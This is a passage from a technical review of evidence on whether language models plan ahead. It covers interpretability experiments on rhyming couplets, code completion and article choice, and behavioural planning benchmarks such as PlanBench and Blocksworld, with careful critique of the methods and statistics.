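Maar and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right. There were only ten test questions for each answer, so if the keys question was one of them, that question accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%. The larger effect, in the top row, doesn't fit a plan very well. The model changed its verb about half the time but never changed its numerical answer, as if the vector had affected only grammatical number.

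### Searching for plans in code

Planning ahead is more useful for writing code than for choosing an article such as "a" or "an", since a choice early in a line of code can determine whether the program works. Nainani and colleagues developed a partly automated method of searching for such planning and applied it to Gemma-2-2B. They used sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct a block's output from that output itself rather than from the block's input.

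The obvious approach would be to test every feature at every token. With 26 layers, about 16,000 features per layer and a text of 100 tokens, that comes to about 42 million tests. (The paper gives 4.2 million, apparently an arithmetic slip.) The pipeline narrows the search in five steps:

1. Find the features that the model needs to predict the next token. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position, which together recover at least 60% of the original prediction.
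2. Keep a feature only if the words it promotes most include a token that the model goes on to write later. Nainani and colleagues call this future-token encoding.
3. Group the features that point to the same later token from the same layer and position, about 50 at a time. Suppress each group and let the model write the rest again.
4. If the group passes the test described below, work backward to find the earliest position where suppression still removes the later token.
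5. For the remaining features, repeat the suppression just before the later token is due.

Suppressing a group $S$ means subtracting its features' directions $w_f$ from the hidden state $x$ at that position:

$$x\leftarrow x-\alpha\sum_{f\in S}w_f$$

The paper calls the causal part of its definition of planning "precursor influence". This requires that the next token changes, something after it changes, and the later token disappears. The paper labels features that meet both parts of the definition "planning" and those that matter only at the last moment "improvisation".

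The label "can't say" covers nonsensical outputs. It also covers cases where the later token already appears in the prompt, because the model might then be attending to the prompt instead of planning.

### The comma that leads to a "1"

In one task, the model has to write code that sorts a list such as ('English', 88), ('Science', 90), ('Maths', 97) by the second value in each pair. After `return sorted(marks`, it normally continues with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so the `1` is needed to select the second value.

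The next token is the comma, and the "1" comes eight tokens after it. Nainani and colleagues found features at the word `sorted` that promoted "1" more than any other token. When they suppressed these features with $\alpha=80$, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and ended the function. The program still ran, but it sorted the list by subject name and failed the tests. They interpret this to mean that the model writes the comma because it is going to write "1".

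This is a longer horizon than in the article task, and the altered program is sensible code, which makes it less likely that suppressing the features simply damaged the model. But the comma only commits the model to giving `sorted` some further instruction. The suppressed features might represent sorting by a particular column in general, with "1" as one of the words they promote. A more convincing test would replace the "1" features with features for "0" and check whether the model still wrote the comma and the sorting instruction, but ended with `x[0]`.

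Another of their examples is closer to the accountant sentence. When asked for the largest number that a list of digits can form, the model began its program with `digits.sort()`. Suppressing features for "sort" just before `digits` made it write a different program, which returns only the largest single digit. The model wrote `digits` because it was about to sort them, and the horizon was two tokens.

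A third example shows that the pipeline can mislabel a feature. The task is to "find the nth tetrahedral number", and the correct formula contains $n+2$. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for "2" back to the first layer at the word "find". A transformer's hidden state at "find" depends only on that word and the ones before it, so it can't contain a plan for a formula that depends on the later word "tetrahedral". Suppressing the feature there still changed the program, so a feature can meet both criteria at a position where no such plan exists. There may still be a real plan for "2" at a later position. The appendix casts further doubt on the example because it lists the suppressed token as "1", which is already in the prompt and should have made the case a "can't say".

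### Results on sixty tasks

Nainani and colleagues applied the pipeline to 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned model had solved. They labeled 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They couldn't label the other 36, so the sample can't show how often the model plans. They found no clear rule for when it does, and the model sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

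They then gave the 24 labelled problems to the base model, which solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. The difference is probably not due to chance (p ≈ 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). But planning may not explain it, because problems that require planning may also be harder in other ways. The tuned model's perfect score follows from how the researchers chose the problems. The base model's errors are more informative. On the largest-number task, it planned to use `max` instead of sorting, and suppressing the tuned model's plan to sort reproduced the base model's wrong answer.

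Strong steering is a problem throughout these experiments. Subtracting features for a minus sign with $\alpha=80$ made the model print line after line of quotation marks, and subtracting features for an opening bracket with $\alpha=100$ made it repeat "the" endlessly. Nainani and colleagues exclude such cases, but an intervention can also do milder damage that leaves the code readable. They also try a range of strengths for each group, which gives each group several chances to pass. A useful control would subtract an equally large vector for an unrelated word and count how often the same three changes occurred. Hanna and Ameisen's random features serve this purpose in the grammar experiments, which makes those results easier to trust.

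### Larger models and longer programs

Results on one of these tasks do not reliably predict results on others. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry a planned rhyme in Gemma-2-9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Nainani and colleagues' pipeline labelled many coding tasks as planning but found no plan when Gemma-2-2B completed a couplet.

Few of these experiments extend to larger models. Hanna and Ameisen could test only the outputs of Qwen-3 32B, because their transcoders cover models of up to 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui intervened on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but only for rhyming.

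*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that steering can change a Gemma model's overall approach to a longer program. In one example, the researchers steered the model as it wrote Java, using a representation taken from a program in Haskell, a language that favours operations on whole lists over step-by-step loops. The model still wrote valid-looking Java, but in a style closer to Haskell's. The steering affected much more of the output than a single article or index, but this doesn't show how far ahead the model plans. A general preference for one style could influence each line as the model writes it, without any representation of the later lines.

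*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) claims a much longer range, finding that probes on the hidden states of agents that repeatedly edit code and run tests can predict the outcome of an edit up to 25 steps ahead. Like the probes that predict whole responses, these might detect only how difficult the bug is or how well the work is going. An agent's input also includes its own earlier text, so the probes may be reading a plan the agent has already written down.

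## Intervention experiments on rhyming couplets

Rhyming couplets can reveal longer plans than articles or short answers. The first line fixes the sound that the second line must end on, and several words come before that ending. To find out whether models choose those words to lead up to a planned rhyme, researchers have changed the hidden states of dozens of models around the end of the first line. They agree that this often changes the rhyme, but they disagree about whether the rest of the second line adapts to the new one.

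### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the last word to produce "rabbit".

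Tracing a feature circuit back from "rabbit" showed that important parts of it lay at the line break, before the second line began. Features at the word "it" fed into features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then strengthened features at the end of the second line that promote the word "rabbit".

The researchers tested the circuit by changing these features. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often, and it also changed the words before the rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". In the circuit, the "rabbit" features had also fed into features for comparisons, which promote the word "like", and this may be why the new line no longer contained a comparison.

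The researchers tried suppressing both candidates and adding a feature for "green" at one token at a time. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break.

They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, even though the word usually broke the rhyme. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

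The meadow line is good evidence of backward planning, because it prepares for "green". Other examples are weaker. After a first line about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", but almost any adjective could follow "helpful and". One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal more than the word, or the scoring may have been lenient. The 70% figure also counts only the ending, so it doesn't measure how often the rest of the line suited it.

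The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether the model wrote the other half without planning or whether their auxiliary network, a variant of the transcoders described earlier, missed the features.

Maar and colleagues also point out that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment. They add that the Anthropic researchers did not analyse the hidden state at the last word of the first line. This matters because most open models seem to store the rhyme there.

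### Steering between ten rhyme families

Maar and colleagues tested open models with the steering method from their question-answering experiment. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light" or "boat", and collected 105 first lines for each, nearly all written by Claude models. They used 85 lines per family to compute steering vectors between 20 pairs of families. They kept the other 20 lines per family for testing, and the tested models generated 50 second lines from each.

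After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma-2-9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the "light" rhyme family, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Nearly all the models produced the new rhyme with steering about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without it. The clear exceptions were two small base models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

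A change in the last word shows that the steered state affects the rhyme. To test whether steering had also changed the earlier words to suit the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For example, Gemma-2-9B had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". Without the first line, the model has no indication that "And stood for years, enduring every" needs a rhyme. If it still produces a word like "trick" unusually often, the earlier words in the line must make that ending more likely.

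They define "unusually often" by comparison with the nine other families. If $F$ is the family that the line was written for, the test is whether

$$P(\text{new last word}\in F)\;>\;\frac{1}{9}\sum_{G\neq F}P(\text{new last word}\in G)$$

on average over the lines. Every model passed, down to those with 1 billion parameters. The steered lines did about as well as the others, favouring the new rhyme nearly as much as ordinary lines favour their own. This is the main support for the claim that implicit planning is universal.

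Shared meaning could explain part of this result. Many words in the "light" family, such as "night", "bright" and "sight", concern light or seeing. A second line that follows "night" will often be about darkness or stars, and "light" is then a natural ending even for a model that never plans. The steering vector averages over lines that end in these words, so it may add the subject of light along with the sound. "Bathed in a golden" is consistent with both this explanation and planning. Shared meaning is a less plausible explanation for families whose words have little meaning in common, such as "ship", "trip" and "lip".

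Maar and colleagues also asked how the rhyme reaches the second line. In Gemma-2-9B they identified two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that read from the steered direction. They ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of these two heads with the outputs they have under steering. They then compared the scores of two possible next words, one that the steered model prefers and one that the unsteered model prefers. If $\Delta$ is the first score minus the second, the share of the steering effect that the two heads recover is

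$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{heads replaced}}-\Delta_{\text{unsteered}}}{\Delta_{\text{steered}}-\Delta_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

After "And stood for years, enduring", the unsteered model preferred "every trick", and the model steered towards the "rain" family preferred "sun and rain". $\Delta$ was −2.6 unsteered, 5.48 steered and 4.61 with the heads replaced, so the heads recovered 89% of the effect. Across four such examples they recovered between 59% and 93%. In the example at 66%, $\Delta$ was still negative, so the model still preferred its original wording. The researchers had looked for places around the middle of the line where steering strongly changed the prediction, so these are clear cases and may not be typical.

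Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the last word of the first line and the line break. But they significantly affect the next word only at certain points, usually towards the end of the line. So in this model the rhyme influences some of the words before the last one, mostly late ones.

### Hanna and Ameisen's 985 first lines

Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 models on 985 first lines of couplets, which Qwen-3 32B had written on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme, or about 80% if words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page", also count. Smaller models failed more often.

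For up to 100 successful couplets per model, they traced a feature circuit back from the rhyming word. The larger models usually showed little sign of planning until near the end of the second line, when features that detect an approaching line ending became active. These features made the model attend back to the end of the first line and copy forward the features for the sound of its last word. In the couplet "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid", the copied features represent the sound of "stayed" and promote "laid".

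Strengthening the features for an approaching line ending made the larger models produce a rhyme more than two words early, and sometimes keep rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". With those features reversed, the larger models rhymed fewer than 20% of the couplets, all of which they had originally rhymed. These results are good evidence that the models retrieve the rhyme late, but they don't rule out an additional, earlier influence on the line.

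Hanna and Ameisen steered the sound features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the features for the original rhyme by −3, then added those from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. At best, the models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or 60% counting matching vowels as a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen regard this as moderate success, since the larger models rhyme only about 60% of the time without steering. However, they steered only couplets that the models had rhymed correctly without steering, so 100% is the fairer comparison.

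To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, then had the model complete each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered line to lead to the new rhyme, it should have completed that line with the new rhyme more often than it did the original line. It did so equally often for both. When they turned the steering off, the model completed the steered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

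Steering changed the words before the rhyme in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but not in the two smallest: in the larger models, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than a randomly sampled line did. However, the new lines generally didn't lead to the new rhyme any better. The differences for the larger models were in the direction that planning would predict, but Hanna and Ameisen consider them too small to show strong backward planning.

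Qwen-3 14B showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a small minority of couplets, it had a feature for the rhyming word a few tokens before the word was due. One such feature promoted "night" before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting this feature in a children's story changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature often led to phrases such as "recurring dream". But the model used the boosted word, adapted the words before it and stayed coherent in only about 10% of its outputs. It seems able to plan a short phrase around its last word, which is much less than composing a whole line towards a rhyme.

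### Gemma-2-2B on the carrot prompt

Nainani and colleagues' pipeline found no planning in Gemma-2-2B's answer to the carrot line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They then examined by hand the circuit that produced "habit". It contained about 26,000 feature-position pairs, including one group for sounds such as "t" and "et" and another for compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word. Their working hypothesis is that the sound and the theme of compulsion combine at the end to select "habit". This would be the improvisation that the Anthropic researchers had expected to find in Haiku. The line's wording is also consistent with improvisation, since "a crunchy" leads more naturally to "snack" than to "habit".

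The result can't establish that small models never plan their rhymes, because it concerns one couplet and the method could miss some plans. If Gemma had selected the sound of "grab it" early but not a particular word, the pipeline would probably not have counted that as planning. The pipeline also searched only the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, using auxiliary networks trained on the base model.

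### The handoff to the line break

Haiku represented its planned words at the line break, whereas Qwen3 used information from the last word of the first line. In a May 2026 workshop paper, Ma and Rui compared these two positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiments used probes. Control probes, trained to predict later tokens in 1,200 passages of general text, became steadily less accurate with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, the rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than the control probes did at that distance. The line-break probes also did better than probes at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this advantage rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to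 0.38 in the largest. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the larger models had a clear advantage.

The control shows that the models don't store the eighth token ahead in every kind of text, but not that they have chosen a rhyme. If the line break holds a copy of the word "fright", a probe can learn to guess "night" or "light" from that alone. Ma and Rui acknowledge this, which is why they also used activation patching.

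They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines end in words with similar meanings but different sounds: doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, grief and pain, and fright and fear. In one pair, the first line is "She felt a sudden sense of fright" or "She felt a sudden sense of fear", and the second line starts with "and hoped that". They ran the "fright" version with one hidden state replaced by the corresponding state from the "fear" version. The patch succeeded if the model then rhymed with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear". Because the two words mean nearly the same thing, a change of subject is a much less likely explanation for the new rhyme than in the experiments on rhyme families.

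In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the early layers but abruptly stopped working around layer 30, where patching the line break started to work. Patching the line break worked best in layer 33, where it produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples (95% interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this a handoff, in which the information that controls the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break.

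No other model showed this handoff. Patching the last word at the best layer changed the rhyme in 74% of samples in Qwen3-32B and 86% in Llama-3.1-70B, but patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer. Probes had found rhyme information at the line break in both models, so both encoded this information there without using it. The three smaller Gemma-3 models didn't show the handoff either.

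It is unknown why Gemma-3-27B differs from the other models. Size alone can't explain it, because Llama-3.1-70B is far larger. Tokenization can't explain it either. Gemma has a separate token for the line break, while Qwen and Llama merge it with the comma before it, but the smaller Gemma-3 models divide text the same way as Gemma-3-27B.

The model depends on a few attention heads to carry rhyme information from the last word to the line break. Replacing single heads at the line break had no measurable effect, nor did replacing the three that attended most strongly to the last word. Replacing the top five together, all in layers 28 and 30, produced the other rhyme in 46% of samples. A stricter test changed only the information passing from the last word through these heads and reached 57%, or 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Replacing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

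All the patching figures come from the same five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples per pair at each layer. The success rate in layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui rightly calculate their interval by resampling whole pairs, but with only five pairs the interval is rough. Their second experiment, which used steering vectors for ten rhyme sounds with 100 training prompts each, gives more confidence. They found the same handoff in Gemma-3-27B, where steering the line break succeeded 85 to 95% of the time in layers 30 to 40. Intervening at the line break again had almost no effect in the other two large models.

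Maar and colleagues had found a similar pattern. Among their 23 models, steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in the versions of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma-2-9B, so Gemma-3-27B is probably not the only open model with the handoff. A sparse feature in Gemma-2-9B also suggests this. It is active on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line that ends in such a word, but not on the line break after the second line, when no further rhyme is due.

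The line break is one route for rhyme information in Gemma-3-27B, but the model can rhyme without it. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to the line break, the model still rhymed well. It also rhymed when they blocked attention only to the last word of the first line, and failed only when they blocked both. The name "handoff" may therefore overstate how completely the rhyme information moves to the line break.

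### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while Hanna and Ameisen find little backward planning in couplets, but the two groups set different tests.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| What they changed | The whole average difference between two rhyme families | Sound features found by an automatic rule |
| Where | The layer and position with the largest effect | The end of the first line |
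| First line during the final test | Removed | Kept |
| Steering during the final test | Off | On, then off |
| Evidence of backward planning | The line leads to its rhyme more often than chance | The steered line leads to the new rhyme more often than the original line does |

The first test is easier to pass. A model would pass if a line led to the right rhyme family 15% of the time when chance is 5%. But the line would lead somewhere else 85% of the time, so few people would say that the model had built it around its ending. A result above chance in every model shows that the rhyme, or something that goes with it, has some effect on the earlier words, but not that the effect is large.

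The second test could miss a modest effect. Hanna and Ameisen compare the two versions of the second line with the first line still in place and the model still steered towards the new rhyme. The model can get the rhyme from the end of the first line whichever version it has to complete, so if the wording of the second line slightly favours one rhyme, the results may not show it. With steering off, the first line biases the model towards the original rhyme, which makes the steered line look less suitable than it is. Maar and colleagues avoid both problems by removing the first line.

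The interventions also differ in strength. Hanna and Ameisen say that their rule for finding sound features has only moderate recall, so the intervention leaves many of them unchanged. A model with features for both the old and new rhymes may write a line that fits neither. The steering vector in the other study changes everything that differs between the two sets of first lines, so it is more likely to carry both the complete rhyme and meaning unrelated to rhyme.

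The two groups' findings agree more than their headline claims suggest. Maar and colleagues say that planning is weaker in small models and describe their results as consistent with those of Hanna and Ameisen, who also find that it improves with size. I think "universal" reasonably describes some influence of the rhyme on the line, but the word is misleading if it suggests that a 1-billion-parameter model composes a line around a chosen ending.

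Running each group's scoring on the other's lines would help settle the matter. So would repeating the test without the first line on pairs such as "fright" and "fear". If a line written to rhyme with "fear" still led to words like "appear" more often than one written to rhyme with "fright", similarity of meaning couldn't easily explain the difference. Ma and Rui built suitable prompts, but they scored only the final rhyme and supplied the first few words of the second line themselves, so their results are not evidence for or against backward planning.

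### A plan, or the word the model looks back to?

A further doubt is that every experiment that changes the last word of the first line could change the rhyme even if the model has no plan. That word is part of the prompt, and any model that rhymes has to use it at some point. Suppose a model improvises its second line and attends to "brick" only when it needs a rhyme. If researchers have altered the hidden state at "brick" to resemble the state at "pain", the model will end the line with "rain" because they have in effect edited the prompt.

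Several results suggest that this often happens. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the last word typically works in the lower layers, where a hidden state still mostly represents the word. Four of the five successful patches that Ma and Rui give as examples come from layers 0 to 2, where replacing the state is almost the same as replacing the word. They conclude that every model except Gemma-3-27B relies on the last word throughout the second line. The circuit that Hanna and Ameisen traced in Qwen-3 also uses information from the end of the first line, and does so late.

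So a changed rhyme isn't enough to establish planning when the intervention is at the last word. The evidence has to come from the words before the rhyme. At each step, a model could look back at "pain" and choose a word that makes a rhyme with it easier to reach, without having chosen the rhyming word in advance. That would be backward planning in a limited sense, because the model would be working towards a sound set by the prompt.

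An effect at the line break is better evidence, since a line break has no sound of its own. If changing the state there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information to that position before starting the second line, though it may have moved only the sound. The strongest of the five heads in Gemma-3-27B gives about 99% of its attention to the last word, as one would expect if it simply copies that word. Ma and Rui also leave open whether the model normally reads the rhyme from the line break or only when someone has inserted a different one.

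To show that a model has chosen a word in advance, and not just a sound, researchers need to change the word while keeping the rhyme the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplet allows this because "rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it". When researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", which a change in the remembered sound can't explain. This is the best evidence of a planned rhyme in any language model, though the detailed demonstration covers only one couplet.

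Maar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on open models. After the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", they steered the models at the line break towards either "night" or "light". This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma-2-9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B, a smaller effect than they got by steering between rhyme families. They suggest that planning for a specific word may emerge in larger models. The weaker effect could also be due to limited data, since only a handful of prompts favoured one word strongly enough to compute the steering vectors.

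That experiment measured only the last word of the line. The next step would be to take the second lines that Gemma-3-27B writes when steered towards "night" and towards "light", remove the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and check whether the remaining words still lead to their original ending.

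## What behavioural tests can and cannot show about internal planning

Behavioural tests examine only the text that a model writes, so researchers can run them on closed commercial models whose hidden states they can't read. A correct plan doesn't show that the model planned internally, because it may have recalled a similar solution, followed local cues or improvised well. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B both found a rhyme for "grab it", apparently by different means. A wrong answer also doesn't show that the model had no plan. Some Qwen-3 models that wrote "a" where "an" was correct had active features for the coming noun, but the features were too weak to change the article.

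### Arranging blocks, with and without familiar names

A model asked for a wedding plan can list sensible steps from memory. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often mistake such general knowledge for planning, which also requires fitting the steps together so that someone could carry them out.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) therefore used problems whose solutions a program can check. Most of its examples come from Blocksworld, the block-stacking task that Men and colleagues also used. The prompt gives four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack), the rules, a solved example and a new problem. In one problem, the red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 moved the yellow block to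 the table, moved the red block to the table, and then put the orange block on the red one.

The program accepted this six-step plan because every step was legal and the last one reached the goal. But the shortest plan has four steps, since the red block could have stayed where it was. GPT-4's answer matches what a rule of thumb would produce: put every stacked block on the table, then build what the goal requires from the bottom up. That rule solves any solvable Blocksworld problem with very little looking ahead.

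Plan generation is one of eight tests in PlanBench. In others, the model must find an optimal plan, predict the result of carrying out a given plan, or make a new plan after an unexpected change. PlanBench also has disguised versions of its problems, which replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. The underlying problems stay the same, and ordinary planning software solves them just as easily.

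Early language models did badly, especially on the disguised problems. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report that the best of ten conventional models, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems. None reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, a version disguised with misleading words. GPT-4 improved to only 10% when the prompt explained how to translate the words back.

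OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did much better. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found the same pattern in Logistics, a set of delivery problems. But o1-preview solved only 24% of 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. When the researchers made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

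A large drop in accuracy on disguised problems suggests that a model relies on familiar wording, but it doesn't prove that the model was retrieving stored plans, because strange names also make the rules harder to follow. The failures on long problems are ambiguous too. The preview version of o1 seemed to have a limit on how much reasoning it could write, so it may have reached that limit on problems it could otherwise have solved.

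### Frontier models against planning software

These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. Some of the new tasks have hundreds of blocks and need more than 1,000 steps, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. The planning programs in the comparison had 30 minutes per task on one processor core.

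| System | Ordinary tasks solved | Disguised tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (standard planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

In its written reasoning, Gemini consistently identified four of the disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, so it could have used what it had learned about them in training. It never identified the other four. But recognition doesn't seem to explain its success, since disguise reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in both the recognised domains (from 104 to 97) and the others (from 141 to 134). This comparison assumes that Gemini names a domain in its reasoning whenever it recognises one.

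Models still show weaknesses on newer benchmarks. On *MindTopo* (2026), which tests reasoning about topological space, GPT-6 Astra had the highest planning average, at 49.8%. On the easy level it scored 81.9%, and humans scored 99.9%.

The competition results show that a current model can find long, correct plans when it can write out its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. The plans are therefore mostly explicit, and the scores don't measure how much planning also takes place in hidden states.

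### The argument from constant computation

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue, without relying on benchmark scores, that a language model can't be doing principled reasoning on its own, because it takes the same time to produce its next token however hard the question is. Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. Searching for a proof may take arbitrarily long, and may never end if there is no proof, but the model answers as quickly as it would any other question.

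This is a good argument against a general planner that works entirely within the computation of one token, because no fixed amount of computation can solve planning problems of every size. But a model could still solve problems up to a certain size this way, as the six-layer transformer did when it traced five steps up a tree.

It also does not limit a model that can write as much as it needs, because each written token brings another pass through the network. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate this objection in a footnote, where they reply that chain-of-thought prompts, or training on worked steps, change the nature of the original prompt or training. That reply is reasonable if a person has supplied the method, but less convincing for models that set the length of their own reasoning.

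Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, measured how much Gemini 3 Pro wrote as Blocksworld problems got longer. In most of their problems, each block that has to move into the goal tower starts in a different stack. If $T$ is the set of blocks in the goal tower and $\text{depth}(b)$ the number of blocks on top of block $b$, the shortest plan has

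$$C=\sum_{b\in T}2\,\text{depth}(b)+2(|T|-1)$$

steps. Each covering block takes two steps to remove, and each goal block after the bottom one takes two to put in place. In one problem, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks cover the first and three cover the second, so the plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps.

When Gemini succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, or roughly 1,000 tokens for this problem. The computation per answer therefore grows with difficulty, even though the computation per token doesn't. Failed attempts tended to use more tokens, often near the top of the range. Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model works through the stacks one step at a time in its written reasoning.

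They also rewrote the problems as abstract graphs with no mention of blocks or stacking. Gemini still solved many of them, though it began to fail at a smaller number of goal blocks than with the ordinary wording. Its success makes it less likely that the model was relying on memorised wording. It may still have been repeating a simple procedure, since most of the problems divide into separate stacks that can be cleared one after another. When two goal blocks shared a stack, Gemini's valid plans were about 25 to 35% longer than necessary.

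The paper's claim of near-perfect optimality is also hard to reconcile with its appendix figures. With one goal block per stack, the model solved about 58% of the problems that tested large numbers of goal blocks, but it solved only 21% with the shortest possible plan.

The model's written reasoning may not include every step. The prompt lists the facts about the blocks in random order, so the model has to search them for the right stack. Bohnet and colleagues think hidden representations might help with this search, but say that finding out would require access to the model's activations.

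Maar and colleagues give a different reply to Kambhampati that applies to planning in hidden states. They suggest that a model may use simple, limited heuristics, much as people plan ahead when they speak even though their general planning ability is limited. They point out that fairly simple programs could already write rhyming poetry. To write a couplet, a model needs only a few candidate rhymes and some way of favouring words that suit them. That could fit within a fixed number of layers, as could choosing "an" before "accountant".

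Opaque serial depth, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined in 2026, makes the limit more precise. It is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can interpret, such as a written token. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a specific way to calculate it. In an ordinary transformer, it depends on the number of layers and not on how much text the model has read, because information can only move up through the layers until the model writes a token. Coconut's continuous thoughts increase it because each one returns to the bottom layer without becoming a word.

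### When the answer format hides an ability

An apparent failure can depend heavily on the form of the question. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on questions about planning problems. Some were about landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every successful plan. With written reasoning, the models correctly answered 78% of yes-or-no questions about landmarks, but only 29% of questions where they had to produce the answer themselves.

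Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so the first figure exaggerates the models' ability. But the open question may underestimate it, because a model that fails to list every relevant possibility can still judge one correctly when given it.

Huang and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states of Qwen models to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, which the researchers call an externalization failure. The probe and the model were both wrong in 18% of cases.

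The 32% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe would be right and the model wrong in about 0.66 × 0.50 = 33% of cases if the probe's successes had nothing to do with the model's errors. The probes had also been trained on correct labels, an advantage like the one that probes of response length had over models predicting their own answers. The evidence is better for questions about the result of an action, where the probes reached 88%. Many hidden states there contained the information needed for a correct judgement, even though the models often judged wrongly. But a hidden state can contain information about whether an answer is valid without containing a plan.

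A further experiment narrowed down the source of the failure by giving Qwen3.5-27B one intermediate result. On questions about which states are reachable, the model scored 57% with ordinary written reasoning and 70% when the prompt included a complete, verified list of those states. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35%. Irrelevant text as long as the list made no difference, and a false list lowered the score sharply. The model was apparently much better at using the list than at constructing it.

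### False first steps

A test that looks only at the start of an answer might also underestimate a model. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* proposes that a model can choose its first words badly and then recover as it reads its own output. The idea is that text by people differs slightly from the text a model would write, so a human prompt leaves the model uncertain about which response it calls for. If $I$ is the prompt and $s$ a possible response, then

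$$P(s\mid I)\propto P(I\mid s)\,P(s)$$

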